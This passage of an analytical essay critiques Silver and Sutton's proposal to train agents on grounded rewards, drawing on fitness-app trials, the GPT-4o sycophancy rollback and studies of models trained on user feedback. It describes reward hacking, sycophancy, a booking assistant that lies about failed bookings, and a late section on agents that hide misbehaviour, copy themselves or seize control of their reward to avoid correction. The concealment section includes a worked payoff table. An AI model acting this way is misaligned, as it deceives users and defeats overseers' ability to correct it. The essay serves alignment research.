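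The experiments also show how carefully someone has to set the weights. Only a narrow range of penalties for thirst did better than ignoring it, and the best penalty was 0.04 (the difference between rewards of −0.05 and −0.01). Some reward functions made relieving thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough. Singh and colleagues could find the right value because they ran simulated lifetimes for every candidate, whereas a user has only one lifetime to test the weights. Their agent also could not alter its fitness score, but a fitness assistant may be able to influence both the tracker and the user's opinion.

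### Ways to raise the number

Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning agents of this type, replied to the essay in April 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn mainly through reinforcement, but strongly disagrees that their scheme would let people steer it. Much of his post describes ways an agent could earn a high reward while horrifying its user.

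A fitness assistant could force its user to do endless cardio by threatening to kill them, and stop them from switching it off. It could drug the user, if the tracker counts drugged sleep as sleep. It could also take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. A better tracker would detect the paint shaker but would not prevent the forced cardio, because the user really would take those steps. Similarly, an agent given five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world, then spend it on tutors or on bribing the examiner.

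The paint shaker is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose the assistant earns one point for every 1,000 extra steps the tracker registers in a day. The figures in this table are invented.

| Plan | Extra steps registered | Extra steps walked | Reward | User's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 8 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 34,000 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
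| Arm exercises that register as steps | 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Hard daily runs | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 9, then 2 after a knee injury in week 12 |

The inner search ranks the paint shaker above coaching, by 34 points to 2. A user who finds the tracker in the garage gives a rating of 1, and the outer search must then find a reward function that ranks coaching higher. If coaching also lowers the user's resting heart rate by three beats per minute and the shaker does not, coaching earns 3w₁ + 2w₃ and the shaker earns 34w₃. Coaching then scores higher only if the weight on one beat (w₁) is more than about 10.7 times the weight on 1,000 steps (w₃). Running the shaker for longer raises that threshold.

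A better fix is to stop counting after 2,000 extra steps. A weighted sum cannot do this, but a neural network could learn to. With this cap and both weights set to 1, the shaker would earn 2 points and coaching 5. This is a fair example of the correction Silver and Sutton have in mind. It works because the user noticed the trick and objected before it did lasting damage.

The arm exercises would make the outer search mistakenly increase the weight on steps, because the user sees a rising step count, feels encouraged and gives a 9. The user's final verdict on the hard runs is correct, but it comes after nearly three months of high ratings, during which the outer search has learned to reward the runs. More frequent feedback would not help in either case, because the user sincerely approves at the time.

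### What real step-count trials reward

Researchers have already trained algorithms on step counts, though these had far less freedom than Silver and Sutton imagine. The phone app HeartSteps suggests physical activity when the user might be able to do some. In its first trial, the app sent suggestions at random and did no learning. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that suggestions to walk significantly increased the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A later analysis of the same trial, *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019), estimated that taking the user's location into account could raise the half-hour count by about 22 per cent, or 55 steps,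 which is roughly half a minute of walking.

The second version of the app learned while people used it. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Its reward is the logarithm of the user's steps over the next 30 minutes. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that a window of 5 or 15 minutes might not give the user enough time to act.

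The logarithm reduces the extra reward from very high step counts. If a suggestion raises the count from 250 to 305, the reward goes up by about 0.2. If a paint shaker raised it from 250 to 3,000, the reward would go up by about 2.5. The shaker would add 50 times as many steps to the count as the suggestion but only about 12 times as much reward, which is still a large advantage. HeartSteps avoids this danger only because its algorithm has just two options, sending a suggestion or doing nothing.

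Liao and colleagues restricted even that choice. The app sends nothing when its sensors indicate that the user might be driving. Otherwise, the probability of sending a suggestion stays between 10 and 80 per cent, so that the algorithm keeps exploring and the researchers can analyse the data afterwards. They also had to allow for noise in the reward, because a wristband can count hand movements as steps. The arm exercises in the invented example would be miscounted in the same way.

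A half-hour reward, however, takes no account of how annoying the suggestions become, so Liao and colleagues added a variable called dosage. It goes up by one after each interval in which the app has sent something, and otherwise shrinks by 5 per cent from one decision to the next, so the effect of a suggestion on dosage falls by about half in almost three days. The algorithm uses dosage to estimate how much a suggestion now will reduce the user's response to later ones, and weighs that loss against the immediate gain. The researchers did not use the textbook way to make an algorithm look ahead, a discount factor close to 1, because it tends to make learning slow and erratic, and users lose interest quickly. Silver and Sutton's assistant, which is supposed to plan over months, would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

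A much bigger trial tested whether an algorithm that learns from steps does better than a rule fixed in advance. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to four groups for 60 days. The control group got no messages. People in the other three groups got one message a day from the same collection. In the first of these groups, the messages were chosen at random. In the second, a fixed rule chose them using a survey of what kept each person from exercising. In the third, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose them.

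The algorithm's reward was the proportional change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after the message. If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps on that type of day walked 5,500, the reward would be 0.1. The algorithm chose among 12 actions, each pairing one of six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, with morning or afternoon delivery. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages and checked the rest, which a language model wrote. The table gives the extra daily steps in the reinforcement learning group, adjusted for how much each group walked before the trial.

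| Reinforcement learning compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Fixed rule | +238 | +135 |

All three differences in the first month were statistically significant. In the second month, only the comparison with no messages was. It was not among the four comparisons that Lee and colleagues had chosen as their main test, none of which reached significance. Participants had walked about 5,600 steps a day before the trial, so the gain over no messages was around 5 per cent in the first month and 4 per cent in the second. The analysis included 7,711 people and excluded anyone who did not record enough steps in each month, so it provides little evidence about users who gave up on their trackers. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the study in August 2026, and the abstract that Lee and colleagues prepared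 for the journal gives the same step counts.

The comparison with the fixed rule comes closest to testing the essay's claim about prejudgement. The rule relied on expert theory and what users had said about themselves at the start. It sent many messages about opportunities to exercise nearby. Users often disliked these, partly because they depended on pavements or stairs that weren't there. The learning algorithm moved towards messages about people's ability to exercise. It got better results in the first month, as Silver and Sutton would expect, but the evidence that this advantage lasted is weak.

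Neither HeartSteps V2 nor PEARL tested the outer search. Users in PEARL could give each message a thumbs up or down, but the algorithm used these ratings as information about the user, not as reward, and they had little influence on its choices. The exit survey shows how noisy satisfaction ratings can be. In the reinforcement learning group, 37 per cent of respondents rated favourably how well the messages suited them. Nearly 11 per cent of those in the control group did too, although they had received no messages.

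For now, researchers do the outer search themselves, usually between trials. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists several possible rewards for HeartSteps, including step count, people's feelings about physical activity, and their engagement with the app. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built simulated HeartSteps users so that a team could compare designs before enrolling anyone. They did this because a poor algorithm can burden people until they stop using the app, and because changing it halfway through a trial makes the results harder to reproduce. Silver and Sutton want the reward to change during use, which these researchers try to avoid.

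### If every combination is dangerous

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer his examples by pointing to the outer search. He pictures it as a small learning system that uses the user's presses of a "good" or "bad" button to set the weights on perhaps a hundred signals, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits or the number of Facebook likes. He admits that the essay is vague and that he may have misunderstood it. But he calls the range of settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, it makes no difference how cleverly the system chooses among them.

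In the earlier notation, if π\*(w) is dangerous for every w, it is also dangerous for w\*. That reasoning is valid, so the disagreement has to be about whether every setting is dangerous. Byrnes argues that it is, using examples and challenging Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function so that he can show them how an agent would game it. His record on the signals they name is good, but a list of failures cannot prove that no combination would work. His claim is also too strong if taken literally, because an agent with every reward weight set to zero has no reason to force anyone to do anything, or to help. He needs the narrower claim that every setting that makes a powerful agent useful also makes it dangerous.

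Capping the reward looks like the most promising exception, because an agent gains nothing by going beyond the cap. Suppose again that only steps count, that the reward stops at 2 points a day, and that coaching gets the user to walk the extra 2,000 steps on 70 per cent of days and has no effect on the rest. Coaching then earns an average of 1.4 points a day, while the paint shaker always earns 2. The cap has cut the shaker's advantage from more than 32 points to 0.6, which might be too little to matter if getting a shaker takes the agent some effort. An agent that could easily arrange one would still prefer it to coaching.

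The objection also applies to the footnote's version of the scheme, which Byrnes doubts is equivalent to the two-level version. If human feedback is the agent's overall reward, he replies, the agent can earn more by forcing people to give more favorable feedback, or by changing them so that they do.

### Weak agents and short horizons

The objection depends heavily on what the agent can do, because π\*(w) is the best policy among those available to it. In HeartSteps and PEARL, the policy that maximises steps is a timetable of messages. Some timetables would be irritating, but none involves drugs or threats, so the claim that every useful setting is dangerous is false for these systems. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that developers can for some time train agents, watch what they do, and change the reward when something goes wrong. He expects this to fail only when agents can plan well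 enough to get round the correction.

Silver and Sutton propose more than an assistant that schedules messages, though. An assistant that could run code and reach the tracker's settings could inflate the step count by making the tracker more sensitive, without having to shake it. The designers could block that access, as the HeartSteps team in effect did, but then the limit on the agent's actions would prevent the trick, rather than the reward function or the user's feedback.

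Under the definition Singh and colleagues use, a reward function is optimal only for a particular agent and its way of learning. Weights that suit an assistant while it can do little more than send encouraging messages may therefore stop suiting it once it has learned to do more. The essay's agents are supposed to keep learning for years, so the outer search would have to keep adjusting the weights as they learn.

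A short horizon would limit the assistant in a different way. Byrnes considers an assistant whose goal is to improve the user's fitness over the next hour, and concedes that this might weaken its motive to overpower people and force them to exercise. A lower discount factor, γ, has a similar effect because it gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose a scheme takes 30 days to set up and then earns 34 points a day, while coaching earns 2 points a day from the start. When γ is 0.8 per day, coaching is worth 10 points in total and the scheme only about 0.2. When γ is 0.99, coaching is worth 200 points and the scheme about 2,500. The agent with the shorter horizon would therefore choose coaching over the scheme, and would have even less reason to spend five years stealing money to pay for Spanish lessons.

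A short horizon protects people only against plans that take a long time to produce reward. If the shaker is already in the garage, using it adds 34 points a day and coaching adds 2, so the shaker ranks higher at any value of γ. A short horizon also gives up long-term planning, which is the main attraction of the essay's agents. Byrnes points out that other researchers at DeepMind have studied MONA, a technique that restricts how far ahead an agent plans. They regard effective long-term strategies that people can't understand as a danger, whereas Silver and Sutton regard them as a benefit. He thinks both are right, and that the same ability makes an agent more capable and less safe. He finds MONA too limiting and regretfully agrees with Silver and Sutton that AI of human-level generality will probably need long-term goals.

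Most people care about others even when it brings them no advantage, and Byrnes takes this as a sign that some reward function could produce an agent that does too. He is trying to work out how the human brain does it, and he thinks the brain's reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what happens to them. The network that Silver and Sutton describe receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment but not the agent's plans, so it could not compute such a reward.

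## Likes, sales and user satisfaction as reward

A fitness tracker measures the user's body, but many of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list, such as likes, visits, sales and profit, measure what people think of a product or what they do about it. The two-level scheme also uses the user's satisfaction to correct the reward function when it goes wrong. Companies have already trained models on signals like these, so there is more evidence about them than about the fitness assistant.

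Suppose a woman follows an assistant's advice about a headache. Afterwards she can report that the headache has stopped, or she can say that she liked the answer. Both kinds of feedback come after the assistant has acted, but only the first is about her headache. An assistant can earn more praise by being warmer, more confident or more flattering, without relieving any more headaches.

Silver and Sutton do not draw this distinction. A like usually expresses approval, while their examples of grounded rewards from people are reports of consequences, such as how a cake tasted or how tired the user felt after exercise. When they describe how users would correct the reward function, they mention only a "satisfaction level", which could mean satisfaction with the result or with the assistant.

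### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The update was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

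OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. A user asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal scores them 3 and 7. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.0 to 6.2. If its weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 6.4 to 6.0.

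OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback the model had just learned to attract. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

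The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

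It is hard to say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates these changes. The episode gives Silver and Sutton some support, since people noticed a misaligned model and the company corrected it within days. But to correct it, OpenAI's staff had to interpret other evidence and overrule the thumbs signal, which had probably contributed to the problem.

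### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team trained three versions of the model behind the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much their reward depended on "Love Reactions", the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained another model to predict how likely a message was to get one, and combined that prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

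| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes increased because users often give a heart to close a conversation. In the data used to build the predictor, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn. In one high-scoring response, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

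This is good evidence that training on approval can increase approval and make the product worse, because the users were real and the comparison was randomized. The size of the loss is less certain because the helpfulness score came from a model trained on annotators' preferences, which is also a form of human prejudgement. But saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello is hard to defend. Han and colleagues think the lower weight gave a healthy balance, and they saw no repeated goodbyes at that weight.

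### Simulated users, buyers and voters

Five months before the ChatGPT episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, an assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

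In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot to endorse harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy hardly detected the change. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but it steered users away from booking in subtler ways.

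The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. The study shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit people who reward bad behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many such people there are.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the question in sales, elections and social media. They used two small open models, a Qwen and a Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. A model wrote two pitches for the same Amazon product, two statements for the same political candidate or two posts about the same news story. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, explained what they thought and chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience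 members' thoughts.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is how many percentage points above 50 the trained model scored against the same model before training. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
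| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the deception consisted of made-up facts. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models made these errors despite instructions to stay truthful.

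The abstract makes the pattern look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran their deception detector three times, and in two of those runs the Llama model's rate was the same before and after training. The increase for Qwen on social media is much more convincing, since the rate nearly tripled and hardly varied between runs. But the Llama model became less deceptive on the same task while winning more often.

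When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories, the trained models again won more often. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales again rose on average, but election disinformation did not. So the choice of audience affects whether some of the harms appear.

El and Zou ran only one test with people, which compared the Llama model's product descriptions before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, a gain close to that with simulated buyers. This suggests that the gains in persuasion carry over to people, but it does not show that people reward the deception. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and punish false claims.

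Both the simulated and the real buyers chose between two descriptions and never received a product, so nobody could discover that a case was not silicone and return it. A sale like this is a consequence for the seller, whose goal is to sell, but for the buyer it is closer to prejudgement, because she decides before finding out whether the product is any good. A reward based on sales minus returns would have penalised at least some of the false claims.

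### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the person giving feedback first learns how things turned out. Their shopping assistant can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper has a requirement, such as a television with an 8K screen. Liang and colleagues score the result, U, as follows:

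- U = −1 if the shopper buys a product that does not meet the requirement
- U = 0 if she buys nothing
- U = the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, if she buys a suitable one

Suppose none of the televisions has an 8K screen. If the assistant says so, the shopper buys nothing and U is 0. If it claims the cheapest one is 8K and she is 90 per cent sure this is true, she expects a U of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If she rates the assistant at that moment, she will rate the lie above the truth. The true U is −1, which she will discover when she turns the television on.

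Liang and colleagues trained one version of the assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the shopper learned whether her purchase met the requirement. During training, a language model played the shopper. Then 200 people tried the two assistants and rated them before and after learning the outcome.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
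|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average U | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that measured only immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between these assistants, even though one of them left most of its users with a decision they regretted. This is the clearest evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the task made later feedback easy to collect. The researchers gave people requirements with definite answers, such as whether a screen is 8K, and revealed the outcome during the experiment, so nobody had to wait for it.

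Personal advice is harder to score, but users sometimes regret that too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the chatbot. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

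Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, for privacy reasons, so they could not check whether the people who gave a thumbs-up were the ones who later had regrets. They also note that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Still, a signal that favours such conversations would be a poor way to find the ones that went badly.

### The cost of waiting

Asking users later what happened catches some tricks but not others. "Did you board your flight?" would expose the booking assistant that lied about a reservation, but not the one that talked its user out of the trip, since she would answer no and believe the choice was her own. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Asking about satisfaction later helps even less, because a user can stay pleased for months with an assistant that flatters her.

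Even a report of a consequence depends on the user. An assistant might suggest to a user with a headache that she must be feeling better by now, or ask for a report only when it expects good news. Both are harder than earning a like with a compliment, because her head still hurts if the advice was bad.

The larger difficulty is noise. Most headaches go away whatever anyone advises. Suppose 60 per cent stop within two hours after ordinary advice and 65 per cent after better advice. A company would need reports on nearly 1,500 headaches for each kind of advice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. One user with two headaches a month would take more than a century to supply both sets of reports. Approval can be noisy too. Han and colleagues gave each version of their chatbot at least a million prompts, but the 9.7 per cent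 rise in hearts was only just statistically significant.

Waiting also slows down training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on the behaviour of real users. They report that the company can release a new version every five hours. If it waited six weeks to find out whether the code had caused problems, it could release about 200 versions in that time, and the first results would describe a model that nobody was using any more. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older model's data is harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

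The company's results are encouraging for fast feedback based on what users do with the product. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Users have some reason to remove code that does not work, and keeping an edit does not necessarily mean they are praising the model.

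Composer still found ways to avoid penalties. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool request, so the model learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed both problems and changed the training. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. That is plausible for code, since bad code often fails soon after someone runs it, but the harm from bad marriage advice may take years to appear, and the user may never connect it with the advice.

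They expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. If they are right, the better information will partly make up for the longer wait.

Companies that recommend films or products have faced this problem for longer, and they mostly avoid waiting for long-term results. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix system trained with estimates of how strongly a viewer's immediate behaviour predicts long-term satisfaction, because long-term measures are "noisy and delayed". *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) covers recommendations on Pinterest. It defines the ideal goal as the user returning within a set time, but instead uses a measure of what the user does soon after the recommendation. *DMRL* (2026) describes a similar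 approach in advertising, which predicts long-term rewards from early responses.

A prediction like this, unlike the cook's verdict on a cake recipe, can improve because the company can later compare it with what happened. But training a model to raise the prediction can break the correlation that made it useful. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, but the model trained to earn hearts learned to say goodbye. Return visits are also a flawed measure of benefit, because a user who can no longer make a decision without the assistant will come back every day.

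Delayed reports of consequences therefore look most useful to a company with many users. A service the size of ChatGPT could easily collect 3,000 reports about headaches, and the company could use them to check a model before release even if they came too slowly to train every version. They are much less useful for Silver and Sutton's personal reward function, which has to learn what is good for one user from that user's own feedback.

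## A paperclip factory corrected before it does harm

Misleading feedback does the most damage when nobody can undo the result. Silver and Sutton discuss this danger using a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine's only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories because its goal gives it no reason to stop. Silver and Sutton reply that people would show concern before production consumed the planet's resources, and that the reward function could change in response.

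Their reply comes near the end of the essay, in a short discussion of safety that begins with the risks. Silver and Sutton mention job losses and misuse, and they expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. They also warn that agents may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking. These last two problems make each other worse, since a factory owner who reviews her agent's plans once a month has few chances to catch a bad one and may not recognise it when she sees it. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some safety risks, but they argue it may also make agents safer in other ways.

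### The essay's case for safety

An agent that keeps learning can adjust when its surroundings change, whereas a fixed program may go on doing what used to work. Silver and Sutton give broken hardware, a pandemic and a burst of new technology as examples. They think it may matter even more that an agent could notice when its behaviour worries or distresses people and change that behaviour. But an agent can notice distress without having any reason to reduce it. Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory and its reward depends only on output. It may learn that neighbours complain about the night shift and that complaints lead the council to restrict production. To protect output, it could install quieter machines, or it could buy the houses of the neighbours who complain.

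The hardware example is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that has learned to work around faults has the same reason to work around a safety switch. A switch that halts production whenever the warehouse is full reduces output, just as a faulty motor does.

The benefit most relevant to the paperclip factory is correction by trial and error, using the two nested searches described for the fitness assistant. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. A sales manager who finds her staff booking fake orders, for example, can rewrite the bonus scheme. Silver and Sutton claim only that a bad reward function can "often" be corrected this way, and add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". The comparison is reasonable, but the manager can rewrite the scheme only because her staff can't stop her,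 and Silver and Sutton do not discuss an agent that could stop people from changing its reward function.

They also point out that physical experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. A drug designed with AI, for example, still needs lengthy trials. This limit applies only to what an agent has to learn from the physical world, and AlphaProof generated its hundred million proofs entirely on computers. Slow consequences also delay correction, since people may not object to a harm until it appears. If the factory's use of resources doubles every month, and people become alarmed when it reaches 1 per cent of the total, they have less than seven months before it uses everything, or less than seven weeks if it doubles every week.

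Silver discussed the same example on Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025. The host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise her resting heart rate could succeed by getting it to zero. Silver answered that people could give feedback when they began to feel uncomfortable. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagines a system that has the overall goal of supporting human well-being and understands people's signals of distress and happiness. As soon as it made so many paperclips that people became distressed, it would switch to a different combination of measurements. Silver did not claim to have the answers, and said that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

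This version assumes more than the essay does. In the essay, people's feedback adjusts the reward, while on the podcast Silver imagines a system that already has human well-being as its goal. Developers who knew how to give an agent that goal would have much less need to correct it. Byrnes objects to these signals, as he does to other human feedback, because an agent could improve the signals by forcing or altering people.

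### When correction becomes an obstacle

Byrnes agrees that developers can correct today's agents, through what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop". His argument that this will eventually fail runs as follows:

1. Developers control agents by switching them off and retraining them when they misbehave.
2. An agent that plans well enough will foresee this. If it is pursuing something the developers don't want, their intervention is one more obstacle to plan around.
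3. One way around it is to appear well behaved while gathering resources, or copying itself to computers that the developers do not control.
4. Nothing in the reward that Silver and Sutton propose makes an agent care about people for their own sake, so nothing in its motives rules out such a plan.

Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed, since the agent needs only foresight, not malice. He adds that some plans, such as escaping to another computer or editing the reward function, need to succeed only once, so learning from the mistake would come too late.

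The paperclip factory shows why the failure might be sudden. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent assigns one point to every thousand paperclips, uses a discount factor of 0.99 per day, and compares three plans.

| Plan | Daily output | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 20,000 throughout | 2,000 points |
| Open overproduction | 100,000 for 10 days, then 20,000 after people intervene | 2,765 points |
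| Concealment | 20,000 for 60 days, then 100,000 once nobody can intervene | 6,377 points |

If hiding fails, people close the factory after 60 days and the total is 906 points. Hiding is therefore better than overproducing openly only if its chance of success is above about 34 per cent. An agent with a 10 per cent chance overproduces openly, people correct it, and the developers conclude that their method works. A more capable agent with a 50 per cent chance, trained on the same reward, hides. Byrnes expects something similar in reality, with years of impressive and profitable products followed by a sharp change once agents pass a certain level of ability.

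There might be warnings, because some agents would try to hide their misbehaviour and get caught. Byrnes expects developers to train away the misbehaviour they can see and believe they have solved the problem. This prediction about developers is plausible, but a company that caught an agent hiding its output could also decide to stop.

The table depends on the agent still valuing paperclips after people change its reward. It might instead value whatever reward it will receive. If the corrected reward gave 100 points a day for moderate production, overproducing openly and being corrected would earn the agent 10,000 points, and it would have no reason to hide. But such an agent would do just as well by giving itself the points.

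### Controlling the count

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined that possibility in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They begin with an ambiguity in what an agent can learn from its rewards. Suppose a camera counts the paperclips leaving the factory and sends the count to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward depends on the number of paperclips or on the number the camera sends. Both explanations fit the training data as long as the camera works. The agent could test them by holding a picture of a full conveyor belt in front of the camera. The reward would go up, and only the explanation based on the camera would fit that result.

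The agent risks little by running the test compared with what it might gain. Suppose honest production earns 20 points a day, the picture earns 100 a day if the camera's count is what matters, and a failed test loses one day's output. With the same discount factor as before, and ignoring the risk that somebody notices, the test is worth trying if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.25 per cent chance that the count is what matters. After a successful test, the agent has reason to stop anyone from removing the picture. Cohen and colleagues argue that it could always make its reward a little more secure by using more energy and resources, which would put it in competition with people who need them to live.

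Their conclusion depends on several stated assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, and must plan rationally when it is uncertain, including about which tests are worth running. It must not have a strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and it must lose little by testing that explanation against others. It must also be possible for the agent to take control of its reward and to beat people who try to stop it. HeartSteps meets almost none of these conditions because it can only choose whether to send a suggestion. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would have a wide choice of actions and superhuman abilities, so they come much closer to meeting them.

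Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training on reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. In common training methods, a reward strengthens whatever processing in the network led up to it. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to put rubbish in bins. The AI may later learn what the button does, but it has no reason to seize it, because training never strengthened a tendency to pursue the button. A factory agent trained this way might come to value paperclips or busy machines, and have no use for a picture of a conveyor belt.

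Byrnes gives human examples that fit Turner's view. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function. This makes sense for the person, but Byrnes asks readers to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function and finds the agent rewriting it. An agent that does not seek reward has no motive to fake the count, but it may resist a change of reward that would give it different goals, just as people avoid a drug that would change what they want. Turner's argument therefore weakens Cohen and colleagues' case but does little to support Silver and Sutton's.

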